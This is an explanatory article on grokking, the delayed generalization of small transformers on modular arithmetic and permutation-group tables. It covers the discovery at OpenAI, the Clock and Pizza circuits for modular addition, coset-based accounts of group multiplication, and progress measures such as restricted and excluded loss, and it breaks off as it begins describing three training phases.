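# Grokking: from an accidental observation to progress measures and the circuit-efficiency theory

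## How grokking was found and what was observed

Grokking is a pattern that sometimes appears in neural network training. The network first fits its training examples almost perfectly but does no better than chance on other examples. After a long period of further training with no apparent improvement, its accuracy on those other examples climbs, often to 100%. Researchers at OpenAI discovered the pattern by accident, no later than spring 2021, while training small networks on arithmetic.

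Their best-known example is division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 95 + 4 gives 2. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. So 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 49 × 2 = 98, which wraps round to 1. The OpenAI team trained a network on half of all such divisions. Within about 1,000 training steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly. On the other half, it showed very little sign of progress for the first 100,000 steps, and its score came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

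### Training, loss and weights

A neural network contains many adjustable values, called weights, and training adjusts them. Before training, researchers split their examples into a training set, which the network learns from, and a test set (many papers say "validation set"), which researchers use only to check whether the network can handle examples it did not learn from. In a talk included in Girl Geek X's *OpenAI Lightning Talks (Video + Transcript)* (2022), Alethea Power, who led the grokking work at OpenAI, compared the training set to classroom teaching and the test set to pop quizzes that students don't remember afterward.

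Accuracy is the share of questions that the network gets right. With 97 possible answers, random guessing scores about 1%. Accuracy is a poor guide for training because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves it unchanged. Training therefore minimizes a smoother quantity, the loss. For each question, the network gives every possible answer a score, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities: the probability of answer i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all answers j, where z stands for a logit. The cross-entropy loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The loss is ln 97, or about 4.57, when the network gives all 97 answers equal probability, and falls to about 0.01 when it gives the correct answer a probability of 99%.

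Loss can change while accuracy stays the same, and much of the later argument about grokking depends on how this happens. If the correct answer's logit exceeds each of the other 96 by a margin m, the loss is ln(1 + 96e⁻ᵐ), or about 0.004 for a margin of 10 and about 0.0000002 for a margin of 20. Accuracy is 100% in both cases, but the loss still falls as the margin grows, so training keeps pushing the logits apart after every answer is right. On the test set, the same growth raises the loss on wrong answers, because a network that is confidently wrong has a much higher loss than one that guesses evenly.

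A network overfits when it does well on the training data and poorly on the test data. The usual sign is that the test loss starts to rise while the training loss is still falling. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* explains that researchers typically stop training at that point because they assume the network has nothing more useful to learn. This is probably partly why grokking went unnoticed.

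Keeping the weights small is a common defence against overfitting. The weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures their overall size. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero throughout training, so a weight stays large only if fitting the data keeps pushing it away from zero. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, describe weight decay as one of several ways to force a model to be simpler, along with using fewer weights.

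An optimizer is the rule that uses the loss to update the weights. At each step it computes the gradient (how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly) on a batch of training examples, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and another of their squares. It sets the size of each move by dividing the first average by the square root of the second. Because of this rescaling, Adam can keep moving the weights at a fair pace even when the gradients become tiny, as they do once a network fits its training set. AdamW is Adam plus weight decay. After the Adam move, it subtracts ηλw from each weight w, where η is the learning rate (the general step size) and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the values in most of OpenAI's grokking experiments, a weight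 whose gradient stays at zero loses 0.1% of its size per step and is down to about 37% after 1,000 steps.

The networks in those experiments were small transformers, the same type of network as large language models. A transformer reads a row of symbols and converts each into a list of numbers, its embedding. Attention layers then carry information between positions in the row, and ordinary network layers between them process each position separately. A final step converts the result into logits. OpenAI's version had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting the embeddings. Half of the division table modulo 97 contains 4,656 equations, so the network had more than 80 weights per training example, enough to store every answer without learning any rule.

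### The forgotten run

Power described the discovery on 14 September 2022, at a dinner for women in technology at OpenAI's office. Networks that learned mathematics often reached 100% on the training data but failed every test on new problems, Power explained, "like the kid who knows that when you say six plus four" the reply is 10 but cannot add. A coworker running one of these experiments went on vacation, forgot to stop it, and returned a week later to find that the network had learned the task. The team then reproduced the effect many times, on a wide variety of tasks and with two independent implementations, which rules out a bug in one person's code. The name comes from Robert Heinlein's science-fiction novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where "grok" is a Martian word for understanding something so thoroughly that the observer merges with it.

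Quanta Magazine later repeated the vacation story, but it called the dinner a conference and added that automatic testing had alerted the rest of the team to the network's unexpected accuracy. Power doesn't mention automatic testing in his talk, so that detail either comes from the magazine's own reporting or is a mistake.

MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) gives a different account. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI wanted to know how many sums a language model had to see before it could add any two numbers. The models memorised the sums they were shown but failed on new ones. Burda and Edwards accidentally left some of the experiments running for days rather than hours, and found that these had worked. They then brought in colleagues to study the effect.

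In both accounts the discovery was an accident, but most of the details differ. Power describes one run, one forgetful coworker and a week's absence. The magazine describes several runs, two researchers and an unspecified number of days, and doesn't mention a vacation. The accounts could be compatible if the coworker was Burda or Edwards, which is plausible because both co-wrote the paper that followed. But Power didn't name the coworker, and the magazine doesn't quote either man. Power's version has the advantage of coming from a member of the team, but it was part of a motivational talk about persistence, given well over a year after the event.

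MIT Technology Review is also imprecise about the date. In March 2024 it placed the experiments "two years ago", but the work was by then nearly three years old, if not older. The Math-AI workshop's *Accepted Papers* page lists *Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets* as number 20, by Edwards, Power, Burda, Igor Babuschkin and Vedant Misra. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which included the workshop, dates it to 7 May 2021 in its programme, *The Role of Mathematical Reasoning in General Artificial Intelligence*. According to the Math-AI workshop's *Call for Papers* (2021), submissions were due by 26 February and final texts by 12 April. The forgotten run therefore dates from spring 2021 at the latest, and more likely from the winter before. The workshop had a four-page limit and no formal proceedings. Most readers met the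 work in January 2022, when the team released a public preprint with Power as first author, which is why some papers cite it as 2021 and others as 2022.

### Filling in a table of meaningless symbols

The OpenAI team wanted to control exactly how many examples a network was trained on and which ones it still had to predict, so they used tables of binary operations. A binary operation, such as addition, takes two inputs and gives one output. When the number of possible inputs is finite, every result fits in a square table, like a multiplication table. The team hid some cells, trained a network on the rest and tested it on the hidden ones.

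The network received each element of a table as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits and no hint that one symbol stood for a larger number than another. It could learn about a symbol only from how that symbol combined with others in the visible cells, and the task resembles a very large Sudoku. One figure in the paper prints such a table in English, Hebrew and Greek letters so that readers can try to guess the operation.

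The team tried about a dozen operations. Some were addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials in x and y, all modulo 97. Others came from the group S₅, the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other. The S₅ table has 14,400 cells.

Delayed generalization on the division table was the most striking result, but on some tasks the test loss also fell, rose as the network overfitted, and fell again long after the training loss had become very small, in some runs tens of thousands of passes through the data later. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues had described a similar effect in 2018, called double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model gets bigger. The OpenAI team thought that grokking might be something else, because the second fall in double descent begins around the point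 where a model can just fit its training data. In their runs it came far later, and test accuracy never dipped on the way. But according to MIT Technology Review, Lauro Langosco of the University of Cambridge and colleagues argued at a conference in December 2023 that the two are aspects of one phenomenon.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On S₅, with between 25% and 30% of the table visible, removing one percentage point of the data (144 equations) raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. These increases compound, so going from 30% down to 25% would make the wait five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training set, if anything, shrank, since a smaller set is easier to memorize. Anyone who trains for a fixed number of steps will therefore see what looks like a hard minimum amount of data, below which the network fails, but part of that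 minimum is due only to stopping training too early.

The team next compared training methods on S₅, measuring how much of the table a network needed to generalize within 100,000 steps. Weight decay helped most by far, more than halving the data needed compared with most alternatives. Decaying the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero also worked, though less well. Adding noise to the gradients or the weights helped somewhat. The learning rate had to be within a fairly narrow range, spanning about a factor of ten. With a large enough share of the table, some networks generalized without weight decay or added noise.

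Operations in which x and y are interchangeable, such as addition, tended to need less data than those in which the order matters. On the polynomial x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, every network memorized the visible cells but failed to generalize to the hidden ones, even with 95% of the table visible. The team allowed a limited number of steps, and in grokking a network can generalize long after training looks finished, so the failure does not show that a longer run would fail too. Still, the result shows that a short exact formula does not guarantee generalization in a practical amount of time.

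To test how robust the effect was to false data, the team replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with answers from other equations. Every network still reached 100% training accuracy, false entries included, and took about as long as with clean data. With up to 1,000 false entries, generalization to the hidden cells suffered only a little. These networks apparently learned a general rule and also memorised a long list of exceptions. A University of Maryland group later got a different result with a simpler network, as Quanta Magazine describes. After grokking, that network gave the correct answers even for training examples with wrong labels. Whether the memorised exceptions survive evidently depends on the network and how it is trained.

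The paper's tentative explanation was that random noise in training slowly drives a network towards "flat" solutions, in which small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. A long-standing idea in machine learning is that these generalize better than "sharp" solutions, in which small changes affect the loss more. To check, the researchers trained many networks on S₅ from different random starting points and stopped when about half had reached high test accuracy. Sharpness and test accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.80, so the networks that had generalized were mostly the flatter ones. This was a preliminary check on a single task, and the correlation doesn't show whether flatness causes generalization or only accompanies it.

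The team also plotted two-dimensional projections of the embeddings from some of the networks that had grokked. In these plots, the numbers used in modular addition lay in a circle, and the elements of S₅ formed clusters that reflected the structure of the group. The team had not given the networks either structure. The paper did not explain how the networks used the circle, but other researchers have since [reverse-engineered the calculation](#).

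### A headline run without weight decay

The division run that made grokking famous used Adam without weight decay. This is easy to overlook because weight decay had a large effect in the team's other experiments and most later studies of grokking use it.

Weight decay can explain why a network would abandon memorised answers, as Pearce and colleagues illustrate. They trained a tiny network on random strings of thirty 1s and 0s, where the right answer depends only on whether the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s. The network first memorised its 1,200 training strings, using large weights on all thirty digits. Weight decay then shrank the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits, and test accuracy rose sharply as the last of these weights disappeared. With too little weight decay, the network never generalised.

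The division network was trained without weight decay and still generalized, though it took about a million steps. Any theory in which weight decay drives grokking has to explain this result. Some other feature of training may have a similar but weaker effect, or weight decay may only speed up a process with a different cause.

### Two questions

The OpenAI paper established the effect but not its cause. One puzzle is why a network generalizes at all after fitting the training data perfectly. The hidden half of the division table has 4,656 cells, each with 97 possible entries, so there are 97⁴⁶⁵⁶ ways to fill it in. All of them are consistent with the training data. Training loss alone does not distinguish the true table from the rest, so something in the network or the optimizer must favour it.

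The other puzzle is why, if training favours the rule, the network memorises first and then takes hundreds of thousands of steps to learn it. Pearce and colleagues mention a theory that there may be many more ways to memorise a training set than to compute the rule behind it, so training is likely to find a memorising solution first. That would explain why memorisation comes first, but not why the rule takes so long to learn or what the network is doing in the meantime.

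## How a trained network adds numbers on a circle

The circles in the OpenAI team's embedding plots come from a method of modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the method in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) by examining the weights of a small transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113.

The network reads three symbols, a, b and "=", and gives a logit to each possible answer from 0 to 112. It has one attention layer with four parallel units, called heads, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with a single layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the ReLU function, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, with strong weight decay. It soon fitted the training set, and it reached nearly 100% test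 accuracy after about 10,000 passes through the data.

### The algorithm

The numbers from 0 to p − 1 can sit at equal distances around a circle. The number a is then at the angle wa, where w = 2π/p, and its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding b rotates this point by a further angle wb. Because a full turn returns to the starting point, the rotation gives the sum modulo p without an extra step.

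The numbers can also go round the circle in a different order. If w = 2πk/p, counting from 0 to p goes round the circle k times instead of once, and k is called the frequency. With p = 113 there are 56 different frequencies, because k and 113 − k give mirror images of the same circle. The trained network uses only a few of them, called its key frequencies.

For each key frequency, the embedding first converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and MLP layers then combine these four values into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using two identities from school trigonometry:

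cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights score every candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the network can store as weights, so this last step needs only multiplication by constants and addition. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these scores over the key frequencies. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, so the score at every frequency is highest for the c that equals a + b modulo p.

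Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, with frequencies 1 and 2. The right answer is 2, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 9 − 7 = 2. At frequency 1, the number 3 has the coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and the number 6 has (0.62, −0.78). The first two identities give (−0.22, 0.97), which are the coordinates of the number 2. The third identity then gives these scores:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
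| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer would still score highest, but by only 0.38 over its neighbours. Adding the second frequency raises the lead to 1.60.

### Why one frequency is not enough

On a circle of 113 numbers, neighbours are very close together. At frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers next to it score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, a gap of only about 0.0015. No other single frequency gives a larger gap between the right answer and the runner-up, because 113 is prime and changing the frequency only reorders the same scores among the candidates.

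The highest-scoring wrong answers, however, are different at each frequency. At frequency 14 they are the numbers eight places from the right answer, because 8 × 14 = 112, one step short of a full circle. Those same numbers score −0.99 at frequency 35, so their scores nearly cancel when the two waves are added. Numbers sixteen places away score well at both frequencies, but they score below zero at frequency 52. Nanda and colleagues describe this as constructive interference, because the waves all peak together at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

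The network they studied uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal multipliers, the right answer would score 5 and the next-highest answer about 2.59, a lead of 2.41. The loss depends on this lead, so the choice of frequencies affects how large the weights must be. To get a lead of 10, a network with one frequency would need to multiply its wave by about 6,500, while a network with these five would need to multiply each wave by only about 4. Weight decay makes large multipliers hard to maintain, so it should favour using several frequencies.

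### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues gave four lines of evidence that the network works this way. They began with a Fourier transform, which splits a repeating pattern into waves and gives the strength of each. In the embedding, only six of the 56 frequencies had substantial strength, and the later layers made significant use of five of them. The logits, as a function of a and b, had 20 strong components out of 12,769. A memorised table would be very unlikely to produce so few strong waves, but their presence alone doesn't show that the network computes its answers from them.

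They then examined the weights from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduced these weights to within 0.55%. The team measured what the combination of neurons corresponding to each wave computes. One combination, at frequency 14, computed 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), plus smaller terms. This nearly matches the first identity, which requires the two coefficients to be equal. Across all ten combinations, the cosine or sine of w(a + b) explained between 93% and 98% of the variation.

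For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a formula containing only sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of two of them, explained more than 85% of the variation in output. The frequencies also stayed separate in the connections from the neurons to the logits. For example, the 44 neurons that worked at frequency 14 affected the logits almost entirely through waves of frequency 14.

The last line of evidence is the strongest because it comes from ablation, which means removing parts of the network instead of only observing it. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When the team removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. This shows that the rest of the logits was mostly noise, although the improvement has no practical importance because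 the network was already right almost every time. In the opposite test, the team blocked the ten combinations of neurons described above, and the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving every answer equal probability.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, passed the same ablation tests. Each had three or four key frequencies, and these differed from one network to the next. (The team also ran versions of these ablations throughout training to [measure hidden progress](#).)

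The account is least complete in the middle step, where the network has to multiply a wave in a by a wave in b. Attention can do this, because the share of attention that each symbol gets depends on the symbols themselves. In Nanda and colleagues' network, a's share at each head was roughly 0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)), plus a similar term in sines, and b got nearly all the rest. If the head carries cos(wa) and cos(wb) forward in those proportions, then, leaving out the sines, its output is

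½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))²

and expanding the square gives the required product, cos(wa)cos(wb).

But only two of the four heads worked like this, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The variations in the other two cancelled each other out, so together they only passed on the sum of the embeddings at all five frequencies. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come mainly from the MLP. Nanda and colleagues showed what the MLP's inputs and outputs are, but didn't show how it does the multiplication.

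### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, tested whether the attention layer has to multiply. They fixed the attention weights on a and b to be equal, so the layer could only add their embeddings. The network still learned addition modulo 59. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and the new algorithm the Pizza, because it works with points inside the circle instead of on its edge.

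The Pizza starts from the point halfway between a and b. Its first coordinate is

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

and the second is the same with a sine in the last factor. So the midpoint lies at the angle w(a + b)/2, half the angle that the network needs, or directly opposite if the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative. Doubling the angle corrects both problems, since a half turn becomes a full turn. ReLU neurons can do the doubling approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value. The final score for c is the Clock's score with an extra factor:

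|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor weakens the signal for some pairs of numbers. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction, and the factor is zero. In the earlier example with p = 7, the numbers 3 and 6 are nearly opposite at frequency 1, where the factor is only 0.22. At frequency 2 it is 0.90. Across the two frequencies, the right answer scores 1.12 instead of 2.00, and the next-highest answer scores 0.36. The sum 1 + 1 has the same answer, but its factor is 1 at every frequency, so it still scores 2.00. A Pizza network should therefore be more confident about some sums than about others with the same answer, and it needs several frequencies partly because each one gives a weak signal for some pairs.

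When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The fixed-attention network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three. A network with ordinary attention, which they classified as a Clock, got every sum right with three. They also trained many networks with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. Those with weaker attention mostly learned the Pizza and those with stronger attention the Clock, with a sharp transition between the two. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock.

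Many of their networks fitted neither description. Embeddings formed circles in only 34% of the one-layer transformers and at most 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. The test for circles was strict, so some networks that failed it may use a slightly untidy version of the same method, but Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks for later work.

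Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the MLP in a Pizza network doubles the angle. Each neuron responds most strongly when the midpoint lies at a particular angle, and its output weights form a wave whose own angle is almost exactly twice as large. ReLU cuts off the lower half of the incoming wave, and a wave with its lower half missing contains a component at double the frequency. Adding up the neurons extracts this component. For infinitely many neurons with evenly spaced angles φ, the sum becomes an integral over the full circle:

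∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

A real network has a limited number of neurons, and each contributes something like one rectangle in an approximation to the area under a curve. Earlier researchers had run the MLP on every possible input, which confirmed that it doubles the angle but didn't explain why. Yip and colleagues used their explanation to calculate limits on the error using only the weights, and they found that the explanation also held for another 150 transformers. They also found weaker waves at twice each key frequency, which compensate when a and b are nearly opposite. These waves can make a Pizza network's logits look more like a Clock's than the basic formula predicts, so logits alone don't reliably distinguish the two.

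Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that the Clock does not arise in practice. They examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in Zhong and colleagues' (2023) trained examples of a Clock and a Pizza. In both networks, the inputs for a given frequency formed a flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. The Clock should have produced a thin ring, because it multiplies before the MLP.

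They then trained 703 networks of each of four types. In the first layer, the input to a typical neuron was close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), and the shape depended on how φ and φ′ were related. When they were equal, the shape was a disc. This was usual in networks with fixed attention, networks with ordinary attention, and plain MLPs that received the sum of the two embeddings. In MLPs that received the embeddings side by side, φ and φ′ were mostly unrelated, and the shape was a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Flattening the torus in a particular way gives the disc, so the team regards all four types as versions of one solution.

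This is strong evidence that standard attention usually doesn't do the multiplying. It fits the heads in Nanda and colleagues' network that only pass on a sum, but it fits less well with the two heads that form products. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained under very different conditions, with 90% of the table and very weak weight decay, while Nanda and colleagues used 30% and strong weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data there is no delay between fitting the training set and generalizing, so many of the newer networks may not have grokked. Both sides agree that the network uses waves at a few frequencies and that these add up to give the right answer the highest logit, but they disagree about where the multiplication happens.

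### Rearrangements instead of sums

OpenAI's networks also grokked the table for S₅, the group of rearrangements of five objects, which has no obvious circle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the same algorithm works there if matrices replace angles. A turn by the angle wa corresponds to a 2 × 2 matrix, and multiplying two such matrices adds their angles. A representation of a group is a set of matrices that multiply in the same way the group's elements combine, and every finite group has some. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c, and takes the trace, which is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The trace is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition it equals 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so Nanda and colleagues' formula is a special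 case.

In a network trained on S₅, Chughtai and colleagues found two representations. One assigns +1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number, and the other assigns each rearrangement a 4 × 4 matrix. The traces of these two representations explained 85% of the variation in the logits, and removing the remaining 15% left the loss unchanged. The team examined networks trained on seven groups and concluded that they all used this algorithm, though networks with different random starting points used different representations.

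In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that each detect a simple property of the combined rearrangement, such as whether it moves object 1 to position 5. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case of +1 and −1.

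Suppose the first rearrangement moves object 1 to some middle position, and the second fills position 5 with whatever is at some middle position. The combined rearrangement moves object 1 to position 5 only if the two middle positions are the same. A neuron can detect this by adding two numbers. The first rearrangement contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on its middle position, and the second contributes the same number with the opposite sign, so the total is zero only if the positions match. There are 25 such facts, one for each pairing of an object with a position, and together they identify the rearrangement. The 24 rearrangements that give a neuron the same number share one feature, such as where they move object 1, and mathematicians call this set a coset. The networks also used other, less intuitive cosets.

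ReLU outputs zero for negative totals as well as for a total of zero, so a single neuron can't tell them apart, and the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. If this explanation is right, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve a trained network. Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 networks trained on S₅, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement. Reversing the sign of one rearrangement's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%.

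Most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits both accounts. The number of cosets that two rearrangements share is correlated with the trace of the corresponding matrices, so a network that only counts shared cosets produces logits that look as if it had multiplied matrices. Even a strong correlation between the logits and a formula therefore can't show which calculation the network does.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each earlier account had missed part of the structure. The matrices are present, but they only rearrange a small set of vectors stored in the weights. For the 4 × 4 matrices of S₅, the set can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object that S₅ permutes. Each neuron compares a pair of vectors from the set.

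Wu and colleagues also tested explanations more strictly, with a program that uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a given network faster than trying every input. With their own explanation, the program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of their S₅ networks, about three times as fast as brute force. They could not prove any useful minimum with either of the earlier explanations alone. Their explanation is clearly better than both, but by their own test it is still incomplete for more than half of the networks.

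### A common template

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tried to bring modular addition and rearrangements together. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10, because each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset and 10 is the only number in both cosets.

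This can't work exactly for 113, which is prime. But a wave of frequency 14 gives its highest score to the right answer and nearly the same score to the numbers 8 and 16 places on either side. McCracken and colleagues call this group an approximate coset. Each frequency picks out a different approximate coset, but all of them are centred on the right answer. This is the constructive interference that Nanda and colleagues described. The idea of approximate cosets also covers the coset neurons of S₅.

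McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers across many moduli and training settings. First-layer neurons almost always followed simple waves. In a wide range of MLPs, the team could replace every neuron with a fitted formula of such waves and keep 100% accuracy. They also proved that, for a modulus n, choosing frequencies at random is enough to give the right answer a good lead when their number is proportional to log n. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly in that proportion. The guarantee is conservative, since for n = 113 their formula requires 11 random frequencies for an even chance of matching the lead, relative to the top score, that Nanda and colleagues' five frequencies give with equal multipliers.

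The evidence for the theorem is weaker. With n = 66, which isn't prime, networks preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets, as the theorem would suggest. But the team had expected networks to use the real procedure wherever the modulus allowed it. Instead, the networks often learned only one frequency that produces exact cosets, along with others that don't. The template covers both the Clock and the Pizza, so a network's fit to it doesn't show how the network multiplies. Its extension to all groups is a conjecture, because the team tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for rearrangements. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' later paper is by largely the same researchers, so it isn't independent confirmation.

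The template also does not explain why networks learn so few frequencies. A one-layer MLP that receives each number as a bare symbol, without a learned embedding, uses all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. Adding a learned embedding or a second layer reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues could produce this reduction at will but did not know what causes it.

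## The view that progress is gradual and can be measured inside the network

For most of a grokking run, test accuracy barely changes. One view is that the network gradually learns the general rule throughout this period, but test accuracy rises only near the end. If this is right, some measurement of the weights should change steadily while accuracy stays flat.

### Hidden progress on sparse parities

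The idea comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which studied sparse parity, the general form of the task that Pearce and colleagues gave their tiny network. Each input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the correct label is the product of the values at k fixed positions. The network isn't told which positions these are.

The task is hard because a guess that includes only some of the relevant positions predicts the label no better than a coin toss. With n = 40 and k = 3 there are 9,880 possible sets of positions, and testing a wrong one doesn't show how close it was. Neural networks still solved small cases when Barak and colleagues tried fifteen network designs on strings of up to 30 values with up to four relevant positions. With a suitable learning rate, every design succeeded in at least a fifth of its trials. Error typically stayed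 near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. The main experiments used fresh examples at every step, so these networks had no fixed training set to memorise. When the team reused a small training set and added weight decay, the networks grokked.

Barak and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that a curve like this results from luck, with random noise pushing the weights around until they happen to hit the right set. In a blind search, the chance of success is the same at every step, so a few runs should finish almost immediately. None did in a million trials. The waiting time also depended mainly on the starting weights and very little on which examples the network then received. A blind search should also go faster in a wider network, which can search more places at once, but beyond a certain width the wait stopped getting shorter.

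They argue instead that the gradient contains a faint signal from the start. In one example, a single ReLU neuron with every weight set to 1 reads 31 values, of which two matter. Averaged over all possible strings, the gradient is about 0.072 in size on each of the two relevant weights and about 0.0025 on each of the other 29. One neuron can't compute the parity, but its first gradient already singles out the right positions, and training can amplify the difference in a larger network. The signal weakens as k grows, roughly in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so noisy estimates from small batches take longer to reveal it. The team proved that a simplified network has an error of at least 49% for nearly all of training, even though the relevant weights grow throughout. The proof for ordinary ReLU networks requires very large batches and a special initialization, so it doesn't cover most of the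 runs in which they saw the effect.

Barak and colleagues used the term "progress measure" for a quantity that reveals such change. It depends on the network's current state and helps predict how long success will take. One of their measures was the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance rose during the plateau and behaved differently when they trained a network on pure noise.

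### The rival idea of a random walk

A few months earlier, Beren Millidge had proposed in the blog post *Grokking Grokking* (2022) that grokking happens by chance. A network with far more weights than training examples can fit those examples in infinitely many ways, and Millidge suggested that with enough weights these solutions join into one connected surface. Training first reaches a more or less random point on the surface, probably one where the network has overfitted. The noise from using a different batch at each step then moves the network randomly across the surface until it reaches a region that generalises. Weight decay would shorten the search by keeping the network among solutions with small weights. Millidge described all this as mostly speculation.

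Barak and colleagues' results count against blind search in general, but their main experiments used fresh examples, so those networks were never moving among memorised solutions. Nanda and colleagues' experiments are more direct evidence against the random walk. Their networks grokked even though they were trained on the whole training set at every step, so there was no batch noise to drive a walk.

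Millidge raised another problem in *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023). A random walk should leave a generalizing region as easily as it enters one, but networks that have grokked rarely lose the ability. Millidge suggested two explanations. Noise may move a network further where the loss surface curves steeply, so that on average it drifts towards the flatter solutions that the OpenAI team had also linked to generalization. Flat regions may also take up so much more of the surface that the network spends most of its time there. The first explanation brings the two views closer because it gives the walk a direction, and curvature could then serve as a progress measure. Kozyrev still defends the random-walk idea in *How to explain grokking* (2024), which models the process as Brownian motion and applies ideas from thermodynamics.

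### Restricted loss and excluded loss

A circuit is a mechanism inside a network that computes the network's output. Nanda and colleagues wanted to track two circuits in their modular addition network: a memorising circuit, which stores the training answers, and a generalising circuit, which adds numbers on a circle. Both contribute to the same logits, so the team used the key frequencies to separate them, which ordinary loss can't do.

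Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split the logits into 12,769 waves. They set all of them to zero except the constant term and the 20 waves that belong to the five key frequencies, then calculated the restricted loss from what was left. The generalising circuit uses exactly the waves that were kept, so the restricted loss roughly measures how well that circuit would perform alone.

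For the excluded loss, the team did the reverse. They removed only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training data, because the memorising circuit has no correct answers for other questions. A list of memorised answers should not favour any particular frequency. If it is spread evenly over all the waves, removing 20 of them takes away less than 0.2% of it. The excluded loss is therefore low when the memorised answers are enough to fit the training set, and high when the network depends on the generalising circuit.

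### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues calculated both losses throughout their main run and divided it into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which in this run is one training step.

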